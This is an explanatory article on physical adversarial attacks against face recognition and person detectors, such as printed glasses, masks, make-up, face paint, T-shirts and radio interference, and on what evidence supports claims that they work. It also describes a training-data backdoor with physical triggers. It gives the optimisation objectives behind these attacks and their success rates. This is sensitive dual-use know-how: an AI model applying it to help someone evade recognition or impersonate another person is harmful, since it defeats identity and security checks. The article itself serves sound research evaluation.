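# Testing adversarial machine learning attacks on people, and what supports a claim that an attack works in the real world

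## What it means to say that an attack works in the real world

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems, which are programs that learn from data how to label an image, a sound or a file. It centers on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. By 2004 researchers had built such inputs against spam filters, and from 2013 they showed that neural networks for image classification fail in a similar way, often after changes too small for a person to see. In its taxonomy of these attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies adversarial examples as evasion, where the attacker changes only the input and not the trained model.

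Much of this work is done entirely on a computer. A researcher changes some pixel values in a stored photograph and feeds the new file to the model. A physical attack happens on an object or a person, before the camera or microphone records anything. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) separates digital from physical attacks by whether they come after or before the image is captured. A physical attacker therefore cannot control how the scene becomes pixels, and light, distance and the angle of the head all interfere with the attack.

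### A pair of printed glasses

In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues described one of the earliest physical attacks on face recognition in *Accessorize to a Crime*. They printed a coloured pattern on glossy paper, cut it out, fixed it to ordinary eyeglass frames and had people wear the glasses in front of a camera. The paper front cost about 22 cents, and the hard part was finding the colours.

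To find them, the attacker first collects photographs of her own face. A program draws the frames onto each photograph in one solid colour, runs the pictures through the recognition model, and works out for every pixel of the frames which small change of colour would push the model's answer in the desired direction. It makes those changes and repeats the process, up to 300 times. Each time it also shifts the frames by up to three pixels and turns them by up to four degrees, because real glasses slip. Written as a formula, the program looks for the pattern *r* that minimises

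Σ L(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

where the sum runs over all the photographs *x* of the attacker. L is small when the model labels the picture as *t*, the person she wants to pass for. TV, total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, since a camera blurs abrupt changes. NPS, the non-printability score, is high for colours that the printer cannot reproduce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much these two practical demands weigh against the first. An attacker who only wants to escape recognition replaces the first term with one that drives the model away from her own name.

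### How the system reaches a match

A face recognition system in use does not compare photographs directly. As Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, describe the usual sequence, software detects a face, locates five landmarks on it, rotates and scales the picture until the landmarks fit a standard template, and crops the rest away. A neural network then turns the crop into a vector, a long list of numbers. Two pictures of one person should give vectors that point in nearly the same direction, and the usual measure of this is the cosine similarity:

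cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity is 1 when the vectors *a* and *b* point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The system reports a match when the similarity reaches a preset threshold.

Raising the threshold makes the software less likely to take photographs of two different people for the same person, which NIST calls a false positive, but more likely to fail to match two photographs of one person, which it calls a false negative. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) plots each algorithm's false match rate against its threshold so that whoever deploys the algorithm can pick the rate that suits the application. According to the same document, false match rates vary with ethnicity, age and sex, so the same threshold can produce different error rates for different groups.

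An attacker may want to dodge recognition or to impersonate somebody else. Dodging works if the software finds no face, or if the wearer's similarity to her own enrolled photograph falls below the threshold. Impersonation works if her similarity to the other person's photograph rises above the threshold. Suppose that a pair of printed glasses lowers a woman's similarity to her own photograph from 0.75 to 0.45 and raises her similarity to a colleague's from 0.10 to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.50, she has dodged recognition but has not impersonated her colleague. With a threshold of 0.40, the same glasses let her pass for her colleague, but the system still recognises her as herself.

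*Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) warns people who alter their photographs for privacy about the second outcome. An altered face can come close to a chosen stranger's and still stay close to its owner's, so anyone who looks at the two best matches will find the owner. The 2016 glasses could not produce this result because the networks they were used against returned only the most probable name from a fixed list, so a wearer identified as someone else could not also be identified as herself.

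Papers also differ over what counts as dodging. Sharif and colleagues meant making the model identify the wearer as anyone but herself, while *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes dodging as avoiding detection. If the system fails to detect a face in a crowd, nobody may notice, but the same failure will not get the wearer through a door that unlocks only for recognized faces.

The usual summary of a test is the attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts. An attempt succeeds when the similarity score falls on the side of a threshold that the attacker wants, so the rate means little without the threshold. A threshold set for one system can't simply be reused for another. Parlayıcı and colleagues explain that it depends on the distribution of similarity scores, which changes with how the software crops and aligns the face. A threshold that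 is too low for the system being tested makes dodging look harder than it is and impersonation look easier.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge, and a success rate holds only under that threat model. The attacker with the glasses wants to dodge recognition or impersonate someone without attracting attention. She can change her appearance but cannot tamper with the model's training data. She also has white-box access, which means she has full knowledge of the model, including its structure and all its internal numbers. She needs this access to compute the colour changes in the way described above.

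Most outsiders have less access. In a black-box, or query-only, attack, the attacker can submit pictures and see the answers but cannot inspect the model. Some systems return a similarity or confidence score, which the attacker can use to see whether a change helped. Others return only the final decision, which gives the attacker much less information. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and hope that the result carries over to the real one. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical kind, and white-box attacks useful for testing a system against the worst case. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, with the attacker knowing, for example, the structure of the model but not its internal numbers.

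A good threat model also specifies what it excludes. *StyleAT* (2026), which proposes a defence for face recognition, fixes the system's operating point (a false positive rate below a target such as 1 in 100), assumes the attacker aims to cause arbitrary errors, and excludes accessories worn in front of a camera, such as printed glasses.

### Three claims behind one phrase

"Real world" has no settled meaning in this literature. Wang and colleagues reserve it for tests on complete systems, such as the face unlock on a phone, in uncontrolled conditions. When researchers themselves photograph people wearing an attack and pass the pictures to a model, Wang and colleagues call it a laboratory setting. NIST applies the phrase to actual fraud against an identity-checking service. Other authors apply it to almost anything printed and photographed. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano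 and colleagues, 2020) criticises this habit, based on seven papers about wearable attacks. It helps to replace the phrase with the specific claim the author needs to make.

**An existence claim** is that the attack can succeed at least once under stated conditions. One wearer, one pair of glasses and one camera can establish it, which may be enough for an engineer who must decide whether a weakness exists. Ten other people failing with the same glasses would not refute the claim, but evidence that the recorded success was not real, or that the pattern did not cause it, would. Such evidence would be that the system also fails to recognise the wearer without glasses, that plain frames work just as well, or that repeated attempts with the same face, frames, model and light never reproduce the result.

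**A population claim** gives a rate across a stated group of people and settings, such as "these glasses let adults dodge this system indoors nine times in ten." A trial refutes it if it draws people from that group, tests them in those settings and finds a rate clearly below the one claimed. If the author never states the group, the claim is flawed because no observation can refute it. The claim should also state what the rate is a share of. Sharif and colleagues took 30 to 50 photographs of each wearer in each session, so a success rate over such a session is a share of the photographs of one face, not a share of people.

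**A deployment claim** is that the attack would achieve a real attacker's goal against a system in use. A single obstacle outside the model can refute it. The camera may check for a living face, a guard may ask the visitor to take off their glasses, or the attacker may be unable to get the access the method requires. Even a test on a commercial product may not establish a deployment claim. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) describes an impersonation attack on Amazon's face comparison service in which the researchers submitted image files directly. It acknowledges that in a physical attack, printing might distort the face and sensors designed to spot fakes could interfere.

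The success rate that matters for deployment also depends on the attacker's goal. If a pattern dodges recognition in 95 of 100 frames and a camera takes 50 frames as the wearer walks past, she would escape recognition in all 50 only about 8% of the time (0.95 to the power of 50), assuming the frames are independent. Under the same assumption, an impersonator who succeeds in 5 of 100 frames and needs only one match in the 50 would get through about 92% of the time. Successive frames of one face resemble each other, so the true figures would be less extreme, but a low per-frame success rate can still be enough for impersonation, and a high one can still be too low for avoiding recognition.

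Authors easily move from claiming that an attack is possible to claiming that it works in deployed systems. The introduction to NIST's taxonomy lists people in glasses "misidentified in high-security settings" among well-known cases of adversarial attack, and cites the 2016 paper by Sharif and colleagues among its sources. In that experiment, three of the paper's authors stood at a fixed distance from a camera, with neutral expressions, in a room without exterior windows. The team had trained both of the networks it attacked, one to recognise ten people and the other 143. Sharif and colleagues thought these conditions realistic for some uses, such as access control inside a building, which is defensible. But no high-security site took part, so the experiment shows that the attack is possible, and the case that it would work in deployment rests on argument.

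### The parts people play

A person can enter an attack in four ways. The wearer carries it on the face, the body or the clothes. The attacker has to make or apply it. An observer might notice it; Sharif and colleagues had in mind both somebody present at the scene and somebody watching the camera feed. And some attacks need a target to be deceived, a person who must do something before the attacker gains anything. (Papers on impersonation use "target" for the person whose identity the attacker borrows. That person may be miles away and need not do anything.)

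| Attack | Wearer | Attacker | Observer | Target to be deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed glasses at a face recognition camera | The person in the frames | Whoever computes and prints the pattern | A guard, or someone watching the feed | Usually none |
| Stickers on a road sign | None | Whoever designs and places them | A driver or a passer-by | None, though a driver may step in |
| Fake login page altered to pass a detector | None | The author of the page | The web user | The same user, who must type a password |
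| Malicious program altered to pass a detector | None | The programmer | Usually none | None, unless someone must open the file |

One person may have several roles in an attack. The researchers who wore the 2016 glasses had also designed them, so their trial could not show whether a stranger could print and fit a pair. A customer who buys a patterned shirt had no part in making it, and may wear it creased or under a jacket.

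The table also shows when a claim needs evidence from people. A claim that depends on how a pattern sits on different faces has to be tested on people wearing it. A claim that depends on nobody noticing the attack needs evidence from human observers, which a camera cannot replace. For malware, researchers need to check whether the altered program still runs and whether the classifier lets it pass. They can check both on a computer, so even a test against a production malware detector may need no participants. All three kinds of claim can be made about malware attacks, but a population claim is then about files.

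### When a study counts as research on people

Whether a test legally counts as research on human subjects is a separate question from how strong its evidence is. In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on people that federal agencies conduct or support. HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), the health department's version of the text, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator either obtains information through intervention or interaction with that individual and uses it, or obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information. *What Is a Human Subject*, from the review board of NTU, a university in Singapore, uses nearly the same words.

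A trial with printed glasses meets the first condition because a researcher hands the frames to a volunteer and takes a picture. Some research on people is exempt from the rule's requirements, but it still counts as research on people. A study of stored photographs usually meets neither condition. The researcher does not interact with the people in the pictures, and the pictures are usually not private information. Information is private only if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording, or gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect that it would not become public. A published photograph of an actor is not private under this definition, even if the face is easy to identify.

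NIST has taken the same view of research that uses more than pictures of celebrities. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) reports that NIST's research protections office reviewed the protocol for the agency's own large test of face recognition algorithms and determined that it was not human subjects research. Romine (2015), in *Determination for ITL Project #ITL-0012*, reported the same decision about face and tattoo recognition research on data collected by the Michigan State Police, though the agency's lawyers still had to review the data transfer agreement. Albert and colleagues conclude that adversarial machine learning work on public, pre-existing datasets often escapes ethical oversight altogether. A paper can therefore make a claim about how an attack will work on people even if its authors recruited no one and no ethics review board asked who those people are.

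## Tests on datasets and simulations, and how well they predict results on people

The easiest way to test a wearable attack is on existing photographs. A researcher takes a public collection such as Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which has 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people, draws the attack onto the faces by computer, and counts how often the recognition model makes the error the attacker wants. This test needs no volunteers, and anyone with the same files and code can repeat it. Whether the result holds for people depends on how closely the drawing resembles a worn object. A few studies have tested the same attack both on a dataset and on people.

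### Pasting a pattern onto a stored face

Wang and colleagues write the drawing step as

x_adv = (1 − M) · x + M · p

where *x* is the stored photograph, *p* is the pattern, and *M* is a grid with a 1 at every pixel that the pattern covers and a 0 everywhere else. The result shows the pattern where *M* is 1 and the untouched photograph where it is 0.

A flat cut-out looks wrong on a turned head, so more careful tests bend the pattern to the face. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) designed a pattern for a fabric face mask. Their software located the landmarks of the face in each photograph, estimated its three-dimensional shape, wrapped the mask around it and converted the result back into a flat picture. It also shifted and rotated the mask at random and varied its contrast, brightness and noise. They optimised the pattern on 500 pictures of 100 people and tested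 it on about 50,000 pictures of 600 people, far more people than would be practical to test in front of a camera.

Some researchers simulate the whole scene instead. *REAP* (2022), a benchmark for patches on road signs and similar objects, contrasts this approach with inserting the patch into real photographs and with small tests of printed patches. A full simulation gives the researcher control over everything in view, but it makes the background artificial as well as the attack.

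### Optimising over random changes

The team behind the 2016 glasses shifted and turned the frames slightly while computing their colours. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed a general method for this, called expectation over transformation. The program looks for the altered input *x′* that maximises

E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

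Here *t* is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, and E is the average over transformations in a distribution *T* that the researcher chooses. P is the probability that the model assigns to *y*, the wrong label the attacker wants. The function *d* measures how different the altered object looks from the original *x* after both undergo the same transformation, and λ sets how much that difference counts. At each step the program draws new transformations, applies them to the current version of the object, and changes its colours in the direction that improves the objective on average.

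To dodge face recognition, Zolfi and colleagues look for a mask *m* that minimises E[cos(f(R(m, x)), e)]. *R* draws the mask on a photograph *x* with random variations, *f* is the recognition model, and *e* is the vector already stored for the person in the photograph. The average covers many faces as well as many variations, because the same mask has to work for everyone.

Athalye and colleagues compared simulation with photographs of real objects. In simulation, the classifier gave 200 patterned 3D models the team's chosen wrong label in an average of 83.4% of random views. The team then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59. The simulation predicted results fairly well for rigid plastic objects, but the team tested only two and chose the viewpoints by hand.

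Athalye and colleagues state that the method gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution. For the printed objects, that distribution covered camera distance, position, rotation, background, brightness, noise and colour errors. It did not include cloth that folds as the wearer walks, skin that stretches during a smile, uneven strokes of face paint, blur from movement, or a camera that adjusts its exposure and compresses the video. Later researchers have added some of these, and Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, list methods that simulate creases and the warping of fabric. They also note that as the camera moves away, neighbouring colours mix and the fine detail that misleads the model fades.

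Adding every possible disturbance to *T* would not solve the problem. The program can only optimise over effects that somebody has described mathematically. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object, which makes the attack easier to see.

### What printing removes

Printing alone can remove most of an attack's effect. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66. The same patches printed as stickers lowered it only to 0.90, less than a quarter of the digital effect. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed in colour between the file and the print, and pixel values in the camera image changed from moment to moment even under controlled conditions.

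A better simulation can recover some of the loss. According to *We Can Always Catch You* (2021), printed patches were an average of 30 brightness levels darker than their files, and one patch that fooled the model as a file failed when printed. Including blurring and darkening in the optimisation produced a patch that also worked in print. But *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) reports that, in digital tests, the original patch and a simple imitation of its printed version performed about equally well in the same position, which contradicted what the researchers had observed in real scenes.

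*APRICOT* (2019), a dataset of photographed patches, treats a patch's digital performance as an upper limit, because real conditions degrade it. Measuring how much performance is lost requires the same metric before and after printing, which some papers do not use. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports average precision (a summary of how accurately a detector finds people) for its digital tests but an attack success rate for two actors wearing the printed clothes, so the loss cannot be calculated by subtracting one from the other.

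### From blended images to painted faces

*Adversarial Camouflage* allows a closer comparison. Paweł Borsukiewicz and four colleagues at the University of Luxembourg tested face patterns in three stages with ten recognition models.

In the first stage, a program searched for stripes or chevrons that would reduce the similarity a model measured between pictures of the same person. It blended each pattern into LFW faces at 40% opacity and adjusted its colours, width and angle over up to 500 rounds. Some patterns could take any colour, while others had to stay close to a set of reference colours. In the second stage, the researchers used ChatGPT's image generator, running GPT-5.2, to redraw 92 photographs of 32 people as if the patterns were painted on their faces. They used six optimised patterns and two random ones.

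In the third stage, three painters applied patterns to 20 participants, taking five to ten minutes per pattern. The patterns were a random one (pattern 1), an optimised chevron in unrestricted colours (pattern 4) and optimised stripes in restricted colours (pattern 6). The researchers photographed each person without paint and in each pattern, in five poses and at two distances, which produced 800 photographs. Repeats with glasses, for participants who normally wear them, brought the total to 1,120.

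The table gives recognition accuracy in per cent, so a lower figure means a more effective attack. The IResNet and FaceNet models are convolutional networks, which analyse a picture through small neighbouring areas. Two of the IResNet50 models were trained on synthetic face datasets, IDiff-Face and SFace. The last three models are transformers, which relate distant parts of the picture more directly.

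| Model | Pattern 1, generated | Pattern 1, people | Pattern 4, generated | Pattern 4, people | Pattern 6, generated | Pattern 6, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IResNet18 | 88.9 | 99.0 | 16.8 | 97.2 | 65.3 | 96.7 |
| IResNet50 | 90.2 | 95.7 | 31.0 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 82.9 |
| IResNet100 | 76.2 | 98.4 | 11.7 | 95.0 | 47.6 | 95.5 |
| FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | 84.4 | 90.0 | 3.5 | 55.3 | 61.6 | 62.1 |
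| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | 85.7 | 90.8 | 16.2 | 48.7 | 50.2 | 62.3 |
| IResNet50 (IDiff-Face) | 84.4 | 90.7 | 36.5 | 78.7 | 72.3 | 77.6 |
| IResNet50 (SFace) | 88.9 | 90.2 | 4.1 | 68.0 | 60.2 | 67.7 |
| SwinFace | 91.9 | 98.5 | 48.7 | 94.1 | 86.0 | 96.8 |
| TransFace | 95.4 | 97.1 | 49.7 | 90.7 | 91.1 | 91.2 |
| EdgeFace | 94.1 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 94.4 | 80.8 | 94.9 |
| Average | 88.0 | 94.9 | 26.2 | 80.2 | 69.3 | 82.8 |

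Without paint, average accuracy on the participants was 99.5%. With Pattern 4, it fell to 26.2% on generated images but only to 80.2% on people wearing the paint. Results on painted faces varied widely by model. The FaceNet trained on VGGFace2 failed about half the time, and IResNet18 failed less than 3% of the time.

Accuracy was 1.88 percentage points higher on average when participants wore their glasses, and only the FaceNet models did not follow this trend. The participants included Caucasian, African, South Asian and East Asian people. The demographic breakdown is in the supplement, and the main paper gives no accuracy figures for these groups, so the averages above don't show whether the paint works equally well on different skin tones.

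### Whether the ranking survived

Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that their simulation overestimates how well the attack works but generally ranks both patterns and models in the same order as tests on people. If so, researchers could use simulation to choose the best pattern and use volunteers only for a final test.

The evidence on patterns is thin, because the painters used only three of the eight. Three patterns have six possible orders, so a simulation with no predictive value would still get the order right one time in six. The results for these three on generated images were also far apart, at 88.0%, 69.3% and 26.2%. Nobody painted patterns 8 and 5, which were the next strongest after pattern 4, at 45.3% and 53.6%.

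The gap between patterns 4 and 6 shrank from 43 points on generated images to less than 3 on people. Pattern 4 was stronger against all ten models on generated images, but pattern 6 was slightly stronger against three of them on people. No fixed reduction would correct the simulated figures, because the two patterns' effects shrank by different amounts. Compared with the random pattern, pattern 4 lowered the models' accuracy by 62 points on generated images and 15 on people, while pattern 6 lowered it by 19 and 12.

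The order of the models changed more. The rank correlation between the ten models' accuracy on generated images and on people is about 0.38 for pattern 4 and 0.39 for pattern 6, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only ten models, values this low could easily arise by chance. The FaceNet models did badly in both stages, and the transformers stayed in the upper half. But IResNet100 was the third weakest model against pattern 4 on generated images and the second strongest on people.

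The image generator may explain part of this. IResNet100 recognised only 58.1% of generated faces with the second random pattern. In the first stage, its accuracy never fell below 96% across 100 random patterns, and on people with random pattern 1 it reached 98.4%. This suggests that something the generator did to the faces, and not the pattern alone, lowered the model's accuracy. The Luxembourg researchers checked that faces redrawn without a pattern kept their identity, and IResNet100 recognised 99.0% of them, but that check cannot rule out larger changes when the generator had to add paint.

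Other conditions also changed between the stages. The generated images used photographs of different people from a public collection, while the participants posed for high-quality pictures in consistent light. The researchers also reset each model's threshold to suit the unpainted participants on the day. They found that the paint pushed similarity scores towards the threshold but often not past it, so a stricter threshold would have produced more successful attacks. Several participants reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore an optimised pattern, and the researchers suspect that Face ID uses a stricter threshold. A cleaner test of the simulation would add the patterns by computer to unpainted photographs of the same 20 people, then score the digital and real paint at the same thresholds.

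### A mask and make-up

The fabric mask lost much less of its effect when tested on people. When the mask was drawn onto stored images of faces, the system recognised the person in 0.4% of cases. Zolfi and colleagues then asked 30 participants to walk down a corridor in front of a camera. The system recognised them in 5.72% of the frames in which it found a face, or 4.61% when the mask was made of paper. The ranking was also the same in both tests, and this time the comparison covered every kind of mask in the digital test. People without a mask were easiest to recognise, followed by those in blue or randomly coloured masks, then those in masks printed with the lower half of an ordinary face, and then those in the adversarial mask.

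One likely reason for the agreement is that the attack could lose some of its strength and still succeed, since the mask reduced the average similarity to about 0.1 in simulation and the corridor system's threshold was 0.38. The mask also covers much of the face and keeps its shape, which makes it easier to simulate than paint. Finally, the researchers attacked the model they had used to design the pattern, though they report similar results in the corridor with models they had not used to design it.

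Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, found a different mismatch between digital and physical results. They used a computer to choose make-up for each of 20 participants and tested it on a frontal photograph. A make-up artist then copied it onto the participant's face. In the digital test, the face recognition system recognised everyone with random make-up and nobody with adversarial make-up. In a corridor with two cameras, it recognised people in 47.57% of frames without make-up, 33.73% with random make-up and 1.22% with adversarial make-up.

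The digital test correctly predicted that adversarial make-up would work, but it also predicted that random make-up would have no effect. In the corridor, random make-up lowered recognition by 14 points, about 30% of the 46-point fall with adversarial make-up. Recognition was also much harder in the corridor even without make-up, although the same people had been recognisable in every original photograph. Anyone who compared the 1.22% recognition rate in the corridor with the 100% rate in the photographs would attribute losses caused by distance, angle, light and cosmetics in general to the adversarial design. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues similarly, for patches, that researchers need to measure how well the system works without the attack in each environment where they test it.

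### The case for leaving people out

Some researchers test on few people, or none, because of practical obstacles. *Masked Faces with Faced Masks* (2022) could not recruit anyone to wear its masks because of COVID-19 restrictions, so its "physical attack" results come from synthesised images. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) attributes its small number of participants to the difficulty of physical tests.

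Testing without people also has an advantage, because people vary too much between trials. If a volunteer stands a little differently when she wears a second patch, the researcher cannot tell whether the patch or the posture changed the result. Bagley and colleagues therefore replaced people with life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities and showed the patches on a screen fixed in front of the cut-outs. They could change the patch without moving anything, and repeat the test at distances of 2 to 9 metres and from many angles.

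This setup is good for comparing patches. Bagley and colleagues found that their own designs usually beat an older one on the cut-outs, as they had in the digital test, although performance varied erratically at some distances. In tests on real people, poses could be repeated only approximately, so the researchers warn against comparing the scores directly. Both kinds of patch failed under most of the movements and rotations they tried. Against detectors not used to design them, the patches had some success on stored images, but the researchers describe the physical results as not good enough to report.

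Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, tested an attack on the camera itself, using photographs instead of live faces. They held a loop of copper wire around a Samsung phone and sent a radio-frequency signal through it. The resulting field disturbed the camera sensor and drew coloured vertical lines across the picture. They displayed stored photographs of 50 people on a laptop and filmed each for eight seconds with the interference and eight seconds without. They say they chose this design because it exposes every condition to the same physical noise, regardless of a person's expression or pose, and because other laboratories can easily repeat the test.

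They ran the frames through seven face matchers, with thresholds set to accept 0.1% of pairs of different people. With the interference on, a matcher built on Meta's DINOv3 model went from rejecting 0.66% of genuine pairs to rejecting all of them. VeriLook, a commercial product, went from rejecting 0% to 22%. Two other matchers made no errors with or without the interference. For the remaining three, the rejection rate rose by about two points, from between 5% and 6% to about 8%.

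The paper nevertheless counts the attack as successful against five of the seven matchers. It measures success by the share of people for whom the error rate rose at all, which was 56% to 58% for the three matchers whose error rates barely changed. Even if the interference had no effect, about half of the people would show a rise from chance fluctuation. The evidence is much clearer for DINOv3 and VeriLook.

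For those two, the design supports the claim that interference can make a face matcher fail on pictures from an unmodified phone. Both conditions used the same still photographs, so a change of pose or expression cannot explain the difference. The design also supports comparisons between matchers, since all seven received the same frames, and others can check these comparisons using the published videos and code. Leaving people out weakens the evidence less here than it would for face paint, because the attack acts on the sensor and does not depend on how anything fits a face.

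Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that tests with people would not add to the evidence, because the matchers made few errors on clean recordings. But they calculated those error rates by comparing frames from the same clip, and each clip showed one motionless photograph. A phone or door lock compares a live, moving face with a picture taken on another day. Some genuine matches would then lie closer to the threshold, and interference might make the matcher reject more of them. On the other hand, a user could move or try again. The experiment therefore cannot show how often the attack would stop people in general from being recognised.

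A claim that the attack works in deployment would need more evidence than a test on live faces. The researchers kept the loop within 3 centimetres of the phone and ran the recordings through separate matchers instead of testing the phone's own face unlock. They also calculated that, under US exposure limits averaged over 30 minutes, members of the public should stay at least 2.1 feet (64 centimetres) from the centre of the loop. People often hold a phone closer than that, so a trial with volunteers would need short exposures or a weaker field.

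## Trials in which people wear the attack

A trial with real wearers answers questions that simulation leaves open, such as what happens to a printed pattern when the wearer sits down. How well the result applies to other people depends on how many wearers there were, who they were and how the researchers recruited them. In 2020, Albert and colleagues looked for this information in seven papers on wearable attacks and often could not find it.

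### The seven papers

The team considered only physical attacks on computer vision that involved people, so they excluded work on stop signs. They paid particular attention to papers with wide press coverage, whatever their publication status. When a paper didn't make clear who had worn the attack, the team wrote to its authors.

| Attack | People | Details given about them | Press coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
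| Printed patch | Unknown | None | Mashable, The Verge, Business Insider |
| Cap with infrared lights | 1 | None | Boing Boing, Digital Trends |
| Cap with a sticker | 10 | Age, gender | Synced |
| T-shirt for moving wearers | 5 | Gender | VentureBeat |
| "Invisibility cloak" shirt | 1 | None | The New Yorker, Mashable, Ars Technica |
| Printed eyeglass frames | 3 | Age, gender, race | Quartz, Vice |
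| Glasses that trigger a tampered model | 5 | None | NPR |

The six papers with a known sample had 25 wearers between them. Only one gave the wearers' race.

Albert and colleagues argue that results on stored images, however large the collection, cannot replace a test on people, though they do not dispute the papers' results. They also object that the physical tests were often an afterthought. Some teams described these tests too briefly for others to evaluate or repeat. Two of the seven teams had pointed out that their attacks did worse in front of a camera than on a computer.

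None of the papers discussed consent or formal ethics approval, so the people in the pictures may not have known what would happen to their images or how to withdraw. Only the infrared paper mentioned a possible harm. Its team kept the number of volunteers low because the light might pose a medical risk. The review suggests that other teams tested on themselves or on friends, and so did not think of anyone as a study participant. That is plausible, but some teams may have asked for consent without reporting it. The US legal duty that the review cites also does not cover every team, since the one behind the printed patch worked in Belgium.

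The remaining criticism is that the trials had few wearers, many of whom were the authors or their friends and colleagues. Tests of clothing rarely varied the wearer's height and weight or the way the clothes were worn. Albert and colleagues could imagine a physical reason why skin colour or texture would affect some attacks. They write that with so few wearers, readers cannot tell whether such characteristics matter.

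The review also did not measure whether any attack works better on one group than on another, so it offers no evidence that the shirts or glasses fail on particular people. Its seven papers don't represent the field, since press coverage influenced their selection and journalists may prefer a bold title to a careful trial. The review does show how little testing lay behind the attacks that the public heard about. This mattered in practice because advocates had approached several of the review's authors about using such attacks in high-risk situations.

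### What three of the papers claimed

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a printed patch about 40 centimetres square that a person holds in front of the body. It is meant to make YOLOv2, a popular program for finding objects in pictures, overlook that person. When the researchers added the patch to stored pictures of pedestrians, YOLOv2 found 26% of the people it had found before, compared with 87% when they added a patch of random noise.

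They then filmed a printed copy in use. They call this part of the evaluation qualitative and give no number of people, frames or successes, but they conclude that the printed patches "work quite well" and that similar security systems might be vulnerable. Albert and colleagues single out this conclusion as too broad. The claim about similar systems seems modest, because footage of the software failing to detect one person is a reason to suspect that similar software could fail too. But "quite well" is a claim about how often the patches work, and they give no counts to support it.

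Later that year, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) did count how often a detector missed the wearer, in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*. They computed a patch with the Belgian team's code and their own footage, then printed it on a T-shirt. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 18% of frames. This was not a retest of the original cardboard patch, because a T-shirt doesn't stay flat as cardboard does.

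Xu's team made a better pattern by measuring how cloth moves. They filmed a person walking in a shirt with a printed checkerboard, tracked how the squares shifted from frame to frame, and warped the new pattern in similar ways while they optimised it. On stored video, this step raised the success rate against YOLOv2 from 48% to 74%. In physical tests, where one person wore a shirt with the new pattern and walked among others, the rate averaged 57%, with 64% indoors and 47% outdoors. In videos of people and places absent from the training footage, it was 59%. Those videos are the most relevant to a claim about other wearers, because the program could not have adapted the pattern to the people or places in them.

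Xu and colleagues also report where the shirt fails. The success rate was 32% when the wearer sat down, and it dropped sharply when the wearer stood at 30 degrees to the camera. Beyond 7 metres the camera could not see the pattern clearly. A pattern computed for one of the two detectors tested fooled the other in at most 13% of stored frames. These results support the team's claim to have made the first successful wearable that hides moving people, since that claim needs only one working example. But the averages pool frames from different wearers, so they do not show whether the shirt hid everyone about half the time, or hid some people nearly always and others hardly at all.

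Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, photographed one person at ten locations and two distances, facing towards and away from the camera. They took 40 photographs for each of eight shirts and for a control without any attack, or 360 in total. They counted a full success only when the detector drew no box around the person. Shirts with the pattern for YOLOv2 succeeded about half the time but did not work well against other detectors.

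Some of their controls were good. In an earlier round with printed posters, they held the best pattern upside down, and it performed poorly. The upright poster therefore worked because of its specific pattern, not merely because it covered the body with bright colours. They conclude that digital attacks can carry over to the physical world, though less reliably for detectors than for simpler classifiers. Supporting that conclusion does not require testing a second wearer.

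The title implies more than that, and so did some of the publicity. Albert and colleagues concede that the researchers never say they have invented an invisibility cloak, but object to public claims made outside the paper, citing a page at an online clothing store. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), which was not part of the review, goes further and says in its own text that "anyone wearing" its clothes can evade YOLOv2. That claim covers everyone, so a single wearer whom the detector finds would refute it. The same study reports a success rate of up to 77% for moving wearers, so its own results include failures.

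### Seven objects on ten faces

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020), published the same year as the review, documents its trial much better. It studies a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with the training data instead of computing a special pattern. The attacker adds photographs of people wearing some object, called the trigger, and labels them all with one target person's name. A model trained on these data still recognises people without the trigger but identifies people wearing it as the target. Most earlier work had added the trigger to pictures digitally.

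Ten volunteers posed indoors and outdoors, with and without seven everyday objects used as triggers. This produced 3,205 photographs, 2,670 of them with a trigger. Six volunteers were Caucasian, three were Asian and one was Black, and the paper gives the number of men and women in each group. The researchers' ethics review board approved the study, and every volunteer consented in writing.

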